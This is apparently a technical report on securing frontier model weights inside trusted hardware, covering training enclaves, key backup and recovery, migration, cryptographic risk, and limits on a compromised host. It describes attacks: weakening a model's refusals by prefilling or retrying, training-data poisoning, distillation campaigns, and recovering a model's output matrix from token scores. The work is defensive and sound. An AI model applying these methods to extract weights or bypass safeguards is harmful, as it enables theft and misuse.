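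In the example run, each GPU holds one 128th of a copy of the model, so its share of the gradient is 15.6 gigabytes. To average the gradients over 16 copies by the usual method, each GPU sends nearly twice that, about 29 gigabytes per step. At 50 gigabytes a second, a typical speed for an unprotected network card, this takes roughly 0.6 seconds. At 10 gigabytes a second, it takes roughly 2.9 seconds.

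If the GPUs can send gradients while still calculating, a four-second step hides most of the delay. If they can't overlap the two at all, each step takes about 50% longer. At the 3 gigabytes a second that Chrapek and colleagues cite for protected H100 servers, the exchange would take about ten seconds, and overlapping couldn't hide it. The estimate also leaves out the traffic between the 16 servers that share each copy. The eight-GPU figure therefore can't be reliably applied to a large cluster.

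Larger protected groups should help. Nvidia presents its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, with 72 GPUs and 36 processors, as a single security domain. According to the cloud company Lambda, one rack has 20.7 terabytes of HBM, enough for the example's 16 terabytes of training state, and each GPU has a peak speed of 50 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second. Real training runs below that peak because it uses higher precision for some of the work and leaves GPUs idle some of the time. At a tenth of the peak, one rack would need more than six months for the run, and four racks would need less than two months. The developer would then have to join four boundaries instead of about 250, although much larger runs would still need many racks.

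Joining servers securely is unfinished work. In a conference talk, Nertney and Gilson (2026), who work at Nvidia, presented a multi-server version of the company's confidential computing and described how hard it is to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one system. The evidence has to show that the parts belong to the same system, or an attacker could pass off one machine's report as another's, as the TEE.fail researchers did with an Nvidia attestation.

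In October 2026, Nvidia also introduced Confidential Bare Metal, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). It lets developers of leading models run sensitive work on dedicated servers in someone else's data centre and manage the software themselves. That could suit a developer who rents a training cluster and doesn't trust its operator. It offers little protection against the developer's own staff, who control that software.

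### Training inside a Weight Enclave

Thiergart and colleagues put training, fine-tuning and interpretability research inside a Weight Enclave. Gradients, checkpoints and test copies can then move between machines without crossing the enclave's outer boundary, and the bandwidth cap applies only where data leaves the enclave. This design suits training much better than a seal around each server. But Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether approved task sequences and fused kernels, their remedies for composition attacks, are feasible for training.

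The rules apply to "covered models", which are models above a capability threshold that the developer sets. A model may cross the threshold partway through a training run. If the developer moves it into the enclave only then, a checkpoint almost as capable as the covered model will already exist outside. A run that might cross the threshold therefore has to start in the enclave.

Training data must come from outside, and some of it may be poisoned, meaning someone has planted text to give the model a hidden flaw. Thiergart and colleagues require developers to hold all outside data in a separate staging area until automated checks have cleared it, with people reviewing what the checks flag. They acknowledge that no existing method reliably detects poisoning by a sophisticated attacker. The signed chain of records wouldn't reveal the poisoning either, because it would just record the hash of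 the poisoned data.

The single-site rule seriously constrains developers who train one model across several data centres. At 1 megabit a second, a single 2-terabyte gradient would take about six months to leave an enclave, so gradients would have to travel between sites on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues give the speculative example of reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange gradients by courier once a day. The example run would then need about 60 exchanges instead of 1.25 million, but each site would train alone for about 21,000 steps between exchanges, which ordinary training methods don't do.

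Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether a network link between enclaves could ever be safe enough. For the less sensitive links between SL5 facilities, they require at least two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. They doubt that even several such devices would keep out a state, and they ask for evidence on that question and for new ways to train with physical deliveries.

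### From training to sealed inference

When training ends, the developer has one set of weights to serve and a large number of other copies. A careful handover could go like this:

1. Approved software inside the training boundary converts the 32-bit weights to the smaller format for serving. It encrypts the result with a key that only the sealed inference hardware can obtain.
2. The inference hardware loads the model, and the developer checks that it gives the expected answers.
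3. The developer lists every other copy: checkpoints, intermediate files from the conversion, test copies, researchers' extracts, backups and failed drives waiting for disposal.
4. The developer moves any copy worth keeping into protected storage and deletes the keys to the rest.
5. Operators clear the memory of the training machines before using them for anything else.

Deleting keys is much quicker than overwriting thousands of terabytes, and it also works on a drive too broken to accept commands. But it has no effect on a copy that someone saved unencrypted or encrypted with a different key, so the list in step 3 is very important.

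The training team is badly placed to certify the result, since it made the copies and may want to keep some. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that two people approve any operation on protected weights, at least one of them a custodian with the highest clearance. The same rule could cover deleting keys. An outside auditor could then compare the list of copies with the key service's log.

No certifier can prove that weights were deleted in the way that an HSM can prove where a key came from. Hardware can sign a statement that it has erased a key, but that doesn't rule out someone having copied the weights a month earlier. Evidence of deletion has to come from controls that were in place during training. If every checkpoint was encrypted before it left the hardware, and only attested machines could obtain the keys, the log shows which machines could have read each checkpoint. A developer that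 starts sealing at deployment has no such log and can only report that it deleted the copies it knows about.

An attacker who knows that the serving hardware is well secured will look for an earlier copy of the weights. Some thieves may even value a checkpoint from before the developer trained the model to refuse dangerous requests more than the finished model.

### Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

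Transferring the weights to sealed hardware only once works if training stops before use begins. In reinforcement learning, training and use alternate. The model makes several attempts at a task, such as fixing a program, a grader scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Some servers generate attempts while others update the weights, and the generating servers need the new weights every few minutes.

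Protection slows these deliveries, but probably not enough to matter. Encryption runs separately for each GPU, so a server with eight B200s could load a terabyte in 12.5 seconds, at about 80 gigabytes a second. With an update every five minutes, loading would take about 4% of the time. vLLM's default loader would need 75 minutes for each update, which would make the method unusable.

The training tasks are harder to seal. A model that learns to program has to run the code it writes, and nobody can review and sign each attempt in advance. A developer could run the tasks in confined environments outside the Weight Enclave, as Thiergart and colleagues propose for AI-written experiments, but the model's commands would then have to leave the enclave. If 10,000 attempts run at once and each produces 50 tokens a second, the full output is 8.5 megabits a second, enough to leak a terabyte in 11 days.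 If only one token in ten is part of a command and the rest is reasoning that can stay inside, the same leak takes about 110 days.

Later fine-tuning takes two forms. In the lighter form, the developer keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra ones. A billion extra parameters need about 16 gigabytes of training state, which would fit beside the example model on a server with eight B200s, so this training can run on hardware much like that used for inference. The program still has to restrict what its users can choose, because RAND's warning about freely written loss functions also applies here.

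Changing all the weights requires the full 16 terabytes of training state again, and the model has to return to a training cluster. Training there creates new checkpoints and test copies, which the certificate from the first handover doesn't cover. A developer who updates a model every month would have to repeat the inventory and the deletions each time.

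## Backing up sealed weights and moving them to new hardware

A developer who deletes every stray copy of a model after training may have only an encrypted file and a key left. If the hardware that holds the key fails, the developer loses the model. Owners of hardware security modules (HSMs) face the same risk with their keys, so HSM makers let a key leave one device in a form that only other approved devices can read.

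### How a non-exportable key survives a dead HSM

CloudHSM, a service in which Amazon's cloud division rents out HSMs, is a well-documented example. Each customer has a cluster of HSMs that hold the same keys, and AWS (Amazon Web Services) recommends at least two HSMs in separate zones for any production work. A backup runs at least once a day, in steps that Tutorials Dojo, a training site, outlines:

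1. The HSM encrypts all its keys, users and policies with a temporary key.
2. It encrypts the temporary key with a persistent key that it derives internally.
3. The service puts the result in ordinary cloud storage. AWS cannot decrypt it.
4. If the HSMs fail, the customer restores the backup onto a new one, which can derive the same persistent key.

According to an answer on Amazon's support forum, *Usage of private key after cluster initialization*, these backups open only on authentic HSMs in Amazon's cloud and in the customer's own account. Amazon can't bypass this restriction with its own firmware, because the devices accept only firmware signed with a key that Amazon doesn't have.

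Thales' Luna HSMs can also clone keys directly from one device to another. The *Luna HSM Backup Guide* requires every member of a high-availability group to have cloning switched on and to have the same domain string, a secret the owner enters when setting up the device. Someone with the domain string, the right password and network access could set up their own Luna and clone the keys onto it.

Owners can reduce this risk by requiring several people to act together. Thales' *Partition Backup and Restore* describes backups that need a quorum of people with physical keys. A recovery secret can also be split mathematically, with a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. To split a secret $R$ among five custodians so that any three can recover it, the HSM picks random numbers $a_1$ and $a_2$ and computes

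$$f(x) = R + a_1x + a_2x^2 \bmod p$$

where $p$ is a large prime. The custodians receive $f(1)$ to $f(5)$. Any three of these points fix the curve, which gives $R = f(0)$. Two points fit a curve for every possible $R$, so two custodians together learn nothing.

In practice, "non-exportable" means exportable only to approved devices. The PKCS#11 attributes don't show this, because `CKA_EXTRACTABLE` controls wrapping through the programming interface, while backup and cloning use a separate mechanism. A CloudHSM key marked unextractable can exist in up to 28 HSMs and in 90 days of backups, so a reviewer has to ask who can add a device to the approved group.

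### Two moves to new HSMs

In August 2024, AWS (2024) introduced a new type of HSM that could read the old type's backups. It planned to retire the old type on 1 December 2025. AWS's *How to manage migration of hsm1.medium CloudHSM clusters to hsm2m.medium* suggests building a new cluster from a backup, sending it perhaps 10% of the traffic, and moving the rest if no errors appear. Customers should keep the old backup until they have confirmed that the new cluster has every key.

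Even this well-planned move had obstacles. Customers who used deprecated algorithms couldn't migrate by backup. AWS's *How to migrate 3DES keys* gives a separate procedure for one of these, 3DES, an old cipher whose standard NIST had withdrawn. The old clusters could hold 3,300 keys and the new ones 16,666, so a customer who created too many keys after migrating could not simply go back. In *hsm2m.medium CloudHSM is not available in United States (N.California) us-west-1 region*, a customer complained that automatic migration was approaching but their region still had no new hardware to test.

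An earlier move, from a service built on Luna 5 devices, was harder. Customers could wrap exportable symmetric keys for the new HSMs, but they could not move non-exportable keys. AWS told them to generate new keys, decrypt their data with the old ones and encrypt it again with the new ones, which works only while the old HSM is still running.

The key that encrypts model weights can be replaced, because it has no value of its own. An approved TEE can decrypt the file with the old key and encrypt it with a new one. Replacing a certificate authority's root key is much harder, because the authority has to get the new key accepted on other people's computers.

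### A recovery procedure for a sealed model

The owner can copy the encrypted weights to any number of sites, so the difficult part is backing up the 32-byte key. The attested key release described earlier sends that key to any machine the policy approves, so anyone who can approve a new device can release the model.

RAND's SL4 condition that the key stay inside the TEE rules out a backup if taken literally. A workable version would let the key pass between TEEs that all meet the same conditions, much as Luna HSMs clone keys within a domain. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that insecure backups may compromise the weights' confidentiality, but leave backups out of their design.

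Google DeepMind's 2024 safety framework is stricter. At its highest level, as elsiejang1 quotes it, weights should be "generally not accessible to humans, even non-unilaterally", which rules out access even by people acting together. A backup scheme that let custodians reassemble the key on a laptop would not meet that standard, however many of them had to agree. Custodians should therefore combine their key shares only inside an HSM.

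Suppose a fire destroys the servers that run the example model and the HSM that holds its key. Five custodians hold shares of the recovery secret, and any three can restore it. Two policy owners, who hold no shares, control the list of approved machines and software. An operator builds the replacement system, and an auditor keeps the log but can't approve anything.

| Step | Who acts | How it can fail |
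|---|---|---|
| Before any loss, store the encrypted weights, their hash and the loader program at three sites | Operator | Nobody keeps the loader, so the key opens a file that no one can run |
| Have an HSM create the recovery secret and write its shares to five tokens | Custodians | Three of the tokens end up in the same safe |
| After the fire, log the loss and wait 24 hours for objections | Operator, auditor | An attacker stages an emergency so that people skip the wait |
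| Check that the new HSM is genuine, then insert three tokens | Three custodians | The HSM is a fake that records the shares, or only two custodians can come |
| Approve the new server's ID and software | Both policy owners | They approve an old loader with a known flaw |
| Let the server attest, receive the key and load the weights | Operator | The attestation service is down, or a thief forges the report |
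| Check the hash and ask a fixed set of test questions | Operator, auditor | The hash matches, but newer serving software gives different answers |
| Remove the lost machines from the policy and issue new shares | Policy owners, custodians | A server recorded as burnt was in fact stolen and can still get the key |

The new shares have to belong to a new recovery secret, because old shares still open anything encrypted under the old one.

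The team should rehearse rebuilding the secret from its shares. A rehearsal with a dummy secret doesn't show that the real shares work, but a full rehearsal exposes the real model. A reasonable compromise is to rebuild the real secret in a spare HSM, use it to decrypt a harmless test record, and then erase the HSM.

The log needs a copy outside the owner's control, since an intruder with enough access could edit the local one. If the HSM numbers and signs each entry, a deleted entry leaves a gap in the numbering.

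A model's owner who keeps two recovery sites has to keep their policies synchronized. AWS CloudHSM customers have a similar problem when they copy a cluster to another region, because they must synchronize later changes to users, passwords and keys themselves. If the owner removes a flawed loader from the policy at one site but forgets the other, an intruder can still exploit that loader at the second site.

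### Permanent loss against theft

A larger quorum makes theft harder and permanent loss more likely. Suppose each custodian has a 10% chance of losing their share and a separate 10% chance of giving it to a thief, and that these events are independent. The chance that at least $k$ of the five do either one is

$$P(k) = \sum_{j=k}^{5}\binom{5}{j}\,0.1^{\,j}\,0.9^{\,5-j}$$

If recovery needs $m$ shares, a thief needs $m$ dishonest custodians, and the owner loses the secret when $6-m$ shares are gone.

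| Shares needed | Chance of losing the secret | Chance that a thief gets it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 5 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |

On these assumptions, requiring four shares instead of three is worthwhile only if theft would cost more than nine times as much as loss. If losing the model means repeating a $78 million training run, theft would have to cost more than about $700 million. Adding custodians can reduce both risks. With nine custodians and any five shares required, each risk falls to about 0.09%. These figures assume that the risks to each custodian are independent, which is optimistic because one intelligence agency might recruit several custodians and one accident might kill several.

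Losing the weights is usually less bad than having them stolen, because the developer can retrain the model if the data and code survive but can't undo a theft. If the model could help someone build a weapon, most owners would probably accept a higher risk of losing it to make theft less likely.

An attacker who only wants to hurt the developer can target the backups, since destroying a 32-byte key is enough to destroy the model. HSM services offer some protection against deletion. Securosys, another HSM provider, has a default safeguard against accidentally erasing keys, and AWS lets customers restore a backup within seven days of deleting it.

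### Converting weights for a different chip

A signing key is the same number on every HSM, but a file of weights is often prepared for one kind of accelerator. A new chip may need a different number format, a different order in memory, or a different split between chips. Moving the example model to a chip that works best with 4-bit numbers means re-quantising it, or rounding the weights again. In a simple version, software takes each small block of weights $w$ and computes

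$$s = \frac{\max|w|}{7}, \qquad q = \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{s}\right)$$

The new file stores integers $q$ from −7 to 7 and one scale $s$ per block. The converter program needs the readable weights to find the largest value and do the rounding, so it runs inside a TEE and the owner has to trust it.

Changing only how the weights are split across chips can be easier. On Nvidia's servers, the loader can divide them differently each time it starts. An Ascend-CC file contains code compiled for the Ascend accelerator as well as the weights, so a different chip needs a new file.

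The converter is an unusually dangerous program because it outputs the whole model. It should take the key for the new file from the signed policy, because if the key were an ordinary setting, an intruder could enter their own and get a copy of the model that they can decrypt. Engineers will also want to see where rounding has damaged the model, but the converter should give them only summary figures, such as the average error in each layer.

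Rounding weights a second time usually loses more accuracy, so developers prefer to convert from a more precise copy. At 16 bits per weight, that copy of the example model takes up 2 terabytes. The owner has to keep it as long as another migration is likely and give it the same protection as the version in use.

The new chip may also offer a weaker seal. elsiejang1 reports that AMD's Instinct GPUs have no secure enclave of their own and depend on the trusted execution environment (TEE) in the host's processor. An owner who moves a model to them from Nvidia's GPUs would need to reassess the whole security boundary, even if the conversion went perfectly.

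During the changeover, the owner can first send a small share of requests to the new hardware, as Amazon does. This requires enough accelerators to run both versions. The owner also has to keep the old machines and software in the key policy until switching back is no longer necessary, and then remember to remove them.

### A broken or withdrawn attestation root

Both recovery and migration rely on signatures that trace back to a hardware manufacturer's root key. If someone steals the root key, they can make any computer look like an approved one. The key service then has to stop releasing keys to that manufacturer's hardware immediately. Servers that are already running can continue because they have the weights in memory, but any server that restarts will stay offline.

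A manufacturer might also withdraw a root that nobody has broken, for example when it ends support for an old chip or has to stop serving a country. The owner's genuine machines would then fail the check, and no machine could open the backup even though it was intact.

Owners can prepare for both cases with a second recovery route that doesn't depend on the same manufacturer. An HSM from another company could hold the recovery secret and release the data key to a server whose public key the custodians have checked in person. This route needs at least as large a quorum as the normal one, because a thief who can't forge an attestation report may try to persuade the custodians that attestation has failed.

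### Repair and disposal

A failed accelerator may be unable to run the command that clears its memory. HBM loses its contents without power, though more slowly when cold, so operators can leave a failed board unpowered in a guarded room for a day before moving it. Drives keep their contents indefinitely, so only encrypted data should be written to them.

The board may also still contain a working identity key. If the policy lists that board, a repairer or a later buyer could use the identity key to help request the model's key. The operator should therefore remove the board's ID from the policy before the board leaves, and treat the board as a new delivery if it comes back.

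The safest policy is to destroy failed boards, which means giving up warranty replacements. The 2,000-GPU training cluster in the earlier example would lose about 400 GPUs a year, which would cost $12 million to replace at $30,000 each. For a server with eight GPUs, the cost would be about $48,000 a year.

AWS tells customers to remove a key permanently by deleting it from the HSM and then deleting all existing backups. This takes time because deleted backups can still be restored for a week. CloudHSM also never automatically deletes a cluster's last backup. A developer who claims to have destroyed old training checkpoints by deleting their keys should be able to show that every backup of those keys is gone too.

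### How long the encryption has to last

A thief who steals an encrypted copy can keep it until someone finds a way to break the encryption. The cipher that protects the file itself, usually AES, appears secure. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described an attack, found by its model Claude Mythos Preview, on a version of AES-128 weakened from 10 rounds to 7. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, but the attacker would need to choose $2^{105}$ pieces of text and see each one encrypted, far more than the roughly $2^{36}$ blocks in the example model's file. An owner who wants more margin can encrypt the file twice, using unrelated ciphers and separate keys, though the model will then load more slowly.

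The public-key cryptography used with the file is a greater concern. It protects the data key on its way to the TEE and signs the attestation reports. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

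The joint statement doesn't name any algorithms or give methods, exact discovery dates or the amount of computing an attack would take, so a model owner can't tell from it whether their own key exchange or attestation signatures are at risk. The companies have brought forward their move to post-quantum cryptography by several years, to the first half of 2027, which gives some indication of the urgency.

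Messages that model owners have already sent are also at risk. A thief who has the encrypted file and a recording of one key release only has to break the encryption on that short message to get the weights. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that, according to the US National Security Agency (NSA), adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications. Better algorithms will protect future key releases, but re-encrypting the weights won't help if a thief already has the old file and the recording.

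The security of the replacement algorithms is also somewhat uncertain. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that separate research by Anthropic weakened the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the main post-quantum standards, without producing a practical attack. An owner can reduce this risk by protecting the data key with both ML-KEM and an older method, so a thief has to break both.

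Software can switch algorithms, but an attestation key built into a chip may not be replaceable. According to Otto, the NSA advises listing every use of public-key cryptography and deciding early what to do about equipment that can't be patched. Before buying accelerators, an owner should ask whether the manufacturer can move the chips' attestation to new algorithms after delivery.

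## Limiting what a compromised host can do with a sealed model

In 2011 an intruder at the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar issued more than 500 fraudulent certificates, including one for Google's websites. DigiNotar kept its signing keys in HSMs, but the intruder controlled the servers that sent requests to the HSMs and so could get certificates signed without copying the keys.

A sealed model has the same weakness. An intruder who controls the host can't read the weights but can still use the model, because the hardware answers requests that the host delivers.

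Sealing still limits the damage from a compromised host. The intruder can use the model only until the owner cuts off access, whereas a thief with a copy of the weights can run the model for years and train away its refusals. The intruder is also limited to the owner's accelerators and has to share them with customers, who may notice slower answers. The owner can log every request, provided the intruder can't access the log.

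Nobody can revoke the answers an intruder has already collected from a model, whereas browser makers could reject DigiNotar's certificates once they knew about them.

### What the intruder gains

Commercial services usually check passwords, count tokens and bill customers in a gateway program on ordinary servers in front of the model. An intruder who gets behind the gateway can query the model without being billed or limited, and also bypasses any filters for dangerous requests that run outside the sealed hardware. The model still refuses some requests because training built refusals into its weights. But the intruder can weaken those refusals by writing the opening words of the model's reply, or can retry thousands of times without having an account suspended.

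The intruder may also get other people's prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat protecting the weights and protecting users' data as separate designs, and a system can have one without the other. If the owner has sealed only the weights, prompts and answers may pass through the host in readable form.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives an idea of what someone who controls a model's host can read. Anthropic found that the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek had silently forwarded some of their customers' requests to its Claude models. The forwarded text included internal code from large Chinese companies and working login details for a Russian government database.

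### How much text a month of access yields

Suppose an intruder draws 10,000 tokens a second from a sealed model for 30 days:

$$10{,}000 \times 86{,}400 \times 30 \approx 26 \text{ billion tokens}$$

About 52 million replies of 500 tokens each come to 26 billion tokens. Sending that text over 30 days, at 17 bits per token, takes only 170 kilobits a second. It would fit within a bandwidth cap of 1 megabit a second, at which a terabyte of weights would take 93 days to send. At RAND's upper estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens, the computing would cost the owner about $130,000.

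The 26 billion tokens of collected text are far too few to train a large model from scratch. They are about 0.1% of the 20 trillion tokens that the trillion-parameter example model trains on. But distillers usually start from a model that already writes well, often one with public weights, and use the collected text to improve particular abilities.

Much smaller collections have been enough for that. In early 2025 DeepSeek described training several open models on about 800,000 examples, most written by its R1 model. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition where R1 scored 79.8%. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, they totaled 4 billion tokens, which the intruder would collect in under five days.

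The kind of text matters as well as the amount. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and distillers want that reasoning most. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that Anthropic distilled its own Claude Opus 4.8 as a test. A student model trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summaries of the reasoning.

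So an intruder with a month of access could probably train a student model to acquire most of the sealed model's skill in a few chosen fields. The student wouldn't gain abilities that the intruder never asked about, and the intruder would still need a good model to start from. Because of this risk, Thiergart and colleagues list a model's outputs among the assets that SL5 has to protect.

How quickly the owner reacts makes a large difference:

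| Time until the owner cuts off access | Tokens collected | Replies of 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 72 million | 144,000 |
| 1 day | 864 million | 1.7 million |
| 3 weeks | 18 billion | 36 million |
| 30 days | 26 billion | 52 million |

许 reports that Anthropic has banned some distillers' accounts within two hours of an attack starting. In another case, Anthropic found criminals who had used a company's stolen access key for about three weeks.

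### Distillation by customers

The largest known distillation campaigns didn't involve a break-in. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of one request and its answer. Anthropic reported larger numbers in its September report on misuse.

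| Developer | Period | Exchanges, at least |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Reported in February 2026 | 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | 23 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 3.4 million |
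| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | 12.1 million |

These figures are Anthropic's own, and some of the exchanges served other purposes. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Even so, the volumes suggest that distillers find the material valuable. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

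The developers bought access from resellers who ran thousands of accounts under false identities. Anthropic found one network managing more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixing distillation requests with ordinary traffic. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Sealing the weights would not have hindered these distillation campaigns, because the distillers used the model the way customers do. Distillation would be easier for an intruder on the host. The intruder in the example gets 1.7 million replies a day without any accounts, whereas Alibaba needed more than 3,500 accounts to reach its peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day. The intruder also leaves none of the payment records and network addresses that helped Anthropic trace the campaigns.

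In April 2026, the White House accused China of stealing AI secrets, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). TechRadar reports that the State Department asked its diplomats to raise distillation with other governments. The Chinese embassy in Washington denied the accusations. The NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint warning in September, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies named six companies and said that billions of tokens had been extracted since 2024. CyberScoop quotes the agencies calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

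*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) noted that by mid-October the government had not put the companies on its export blacklist over distillation. AI companies acted sooner. Anthropic estimated from early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99% (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026). Even a 99% cut to a campaign the size of Alibaba's, though, would let 1.5 million exchanges through.

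The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that such blocks, together with new US limits on overseas data centres, were delaying Chinese releases in November. Since both took effect at about the same time, it's hard to tell how much of the delay the blocks caused.

### Recovering weights through queries

Distillation copies what a model can do, but an attacker may also be able to recover some of its parameters by querying it. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues did this through the interfaces that OpenAI and Google offered to customers.

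They exploited the model's last step, which turns an internal list of $d$ numbers, $h$, into a score for each of the $v$ tokens in the vocabulary by multiplying it by a matrix of weights $W$. Someone who collects the scores for many different prompts and puts them side by side gets

$$Z = WH$$

where each column of $H$ comes from one prompt. $Z$ has $v$ rows, one per token, but however many columns it has, its rank can't exceed $d$. Once there are more than $d$ prompts, standard algebra reveals $d$, the width of the model. Factoring $Z$ then gives $WG$, which is the weight matrix multiplied by an unknown $d \times d$ matrix $G$.

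The interfaces returned only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, but customers could add a bias to any token to make it more likely. The researchers used this bias to push tokens into the visible list a few at a time, then subtracted it to work out every token's score.

For under $20, they recovered the whole matrix, up to $G$, for two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its matrix would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. OpenAI, for example, stopped letting customers combine biases with returned probabilities in the way the attack needed.

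This was a small part of each model. If the trillion-parameter example model has a width of 10,000 and a vocabulary of 100,000, the matrix holds a billion parameters, or 0.1% of the total. The algebra works because the last step is a single multiplication, so it doesn't extend to the layers before it. But a sealed system that returns every score makes the attack easier than it was in 2024. Slightly more than 10,000 one-token answers would be enough, and their scores would take up about 2 gigabytes.

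### Separating permission to compute from permission to release

A control is useful here only if it works when the intruder has taken over everything outside the boundary. The intruder can read and change network traffic, replay old messages, set the host's clock, and restart the sealed software or run several copies of it.

Das (2026), in *Beyond Attestation*, starts from the principle that "computation is not authority to release". Attestation shows at the start of a session that the right software is running, but doesn't show whether a particular output may leave an hour later. Das therefore proposes a check on each release:

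1. The model computes the result, and the hardware holds it inside the boundary.
2. Protected software checks the type of output, who will receive it, and how much that person has already had.
3. It deducts the release from the remaining allowance in one indivisible step, so that two simultaneous requests can't both use the last unit.
4. It issues a permission that is valid only for that output and that recipient.
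5. The last component before the outside world checks the permission and, if anything is wrong, releases nothing.

In Das's example, a business partner is allowed to receive 100 answers with detailed token probabilities. The model can still compute a 101st, but it stays inside the hardware. If an intruder restores a software snapshot from when the count was 20, the protected count remains 100. The scheme fails if the same data can leave by another path, such as a debugging tool or a direct transfer to another chip.

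The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF, which develops internet standards. It sets out requirements and leaves others to design the protocol and hardware. *Sangam Das' Statement about IPR related to draft-das-rats-frontier-model-extraction* (2026) discloses a related patent application of about 8,600 pages, which gives Das a commercial interest.

Das applies the check to sensitive outputs and explicitly leaves ordinary answers unrestricted, so people can still use them for distillation. But the owner of a sealed model could count ordinary answers in the same way, and most of the following controls depend on that count.

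### Authorising each request inside the boundary

A user's computer can sign each request with a private key. The signature covers the prompt, the maximum length of the answer, an expiry time and a number used only once. Software inside the boundary checks all of this before the model starts. The host can then delay or drop requests, but it can't forge them or replay old ones.

Most services instead use access keys, which are passwords that a program sends with each request. Anyone who sees one can use it. If customers' encrypted connections end on the host, an intruder there can copy each key as it passes, so the connections have to end inside the boundary.

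Signed requests don't help if the intruder takes over a user's computer. They also fail if the intruder can enrol new users, so the list of approved users needs protection. An owner could sign the list with a key in a hardware security module (HSM) and require two people to approve each change.

### Quotas that a restart can't reset

RAND's *Model Extraction* warns that without rate limits, attackers can collect thousands of question-and-answer pairs and train a copycat model at a fraction of the original cost. To enforce a rate limit on a compromised host, the query counter has to be inside the hardware boundary and keep its count through a restart. Some TEEs have no permanent storage, so a simple counter would reset whenever the intruder rebooted the server.

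Das points out that the hardware doesn't have to save the count after every token. An HSM elsewhere could sign allowances of 10 million tokens, each tied to a key that the TEE generates when it starts. At 10,000 tokens a second, an allowance lasts about 17 minutes, so the HSM would sign roughly 2,600 of them in 30 days. A restart creates a new key and makes the old allowance unusable, so an intruder who forces one only loses the remaining tokens. The HSM has to run custom code that counts the allowances, because with an ordinary signing key it would sign as many as an intruder requested.

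The size of the quota matters as much as its enforcement. Suppose a lab has 500 researchers who may each use 2 million tokens a day. A single quota for the whole lab would have to allow 30 billion tokens a month, more than the intruder in the example took. A separate quota for each researcher would limit someone with one stolen key to 60 million a month.

A public service can't rely on per-user quotas, because distillers can open more accounts. At the same 2 million tokens a day each, Alibaba's 3,500 accounts would have had a combined quota of 7 billion tokens a day. Per-user quotas work best where the owner knows every user personally.

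### Filters and logs inside the boundary

The host can't bypass a filter that reads decrypted requests inside the boundary. According to 许, Anthropic's distillation filter wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of requests, so strict filtering need not ruin the service for honest customers. Distillers also respond to good filters. Anthropic found that Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable and moved to models with weaker safeguards.

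However, filters need frequent updates. One distiller sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for revealing Claude's reasoning, and then scaled up the few that worked. If the filters run inside the boundary, each update has to wait for review and approval, like any other change to the sealed software.

A filter also can't recognise every attack from one server's traffic alone. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for expert data analysis, which looks harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. To find such a pattern, the owner has to combine records from many servers in a place where the intruder can't alter them.

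Logs have a similar problem, because the host carries them to the owner and can stop delivering them. Das also notes that logging an answer after it has been sent can't prevent its release. The sealed software could instead stop answering unless the owner's log server, in another location, confirms each batch of entries, so an intruder who blocks the log also loses access to the model. The entries may contain private prompts, so the software should encrypt them for an auditor.

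### Withholding scores and reasoning

Withholding token probabilities blocks the attack by Carlini and colleagues, as long as the program that picks each token runs inside the boundary. This is possible in Nvidia's server design but not in Ascend-CC, the modified Huawei accelerator.

Someone who receives only text can still estimate probabilities by asking the same question many times. With $N$ samples, the typical error for a token of probability $p$ is

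$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

For a token with a probability of one half, reducing the error to 0.1 percentage points takes 250,000 samples. Most of the 100,000 tokens are so unlikely that they would never appear, so recovering the matrix by sampling is probably hopeless.

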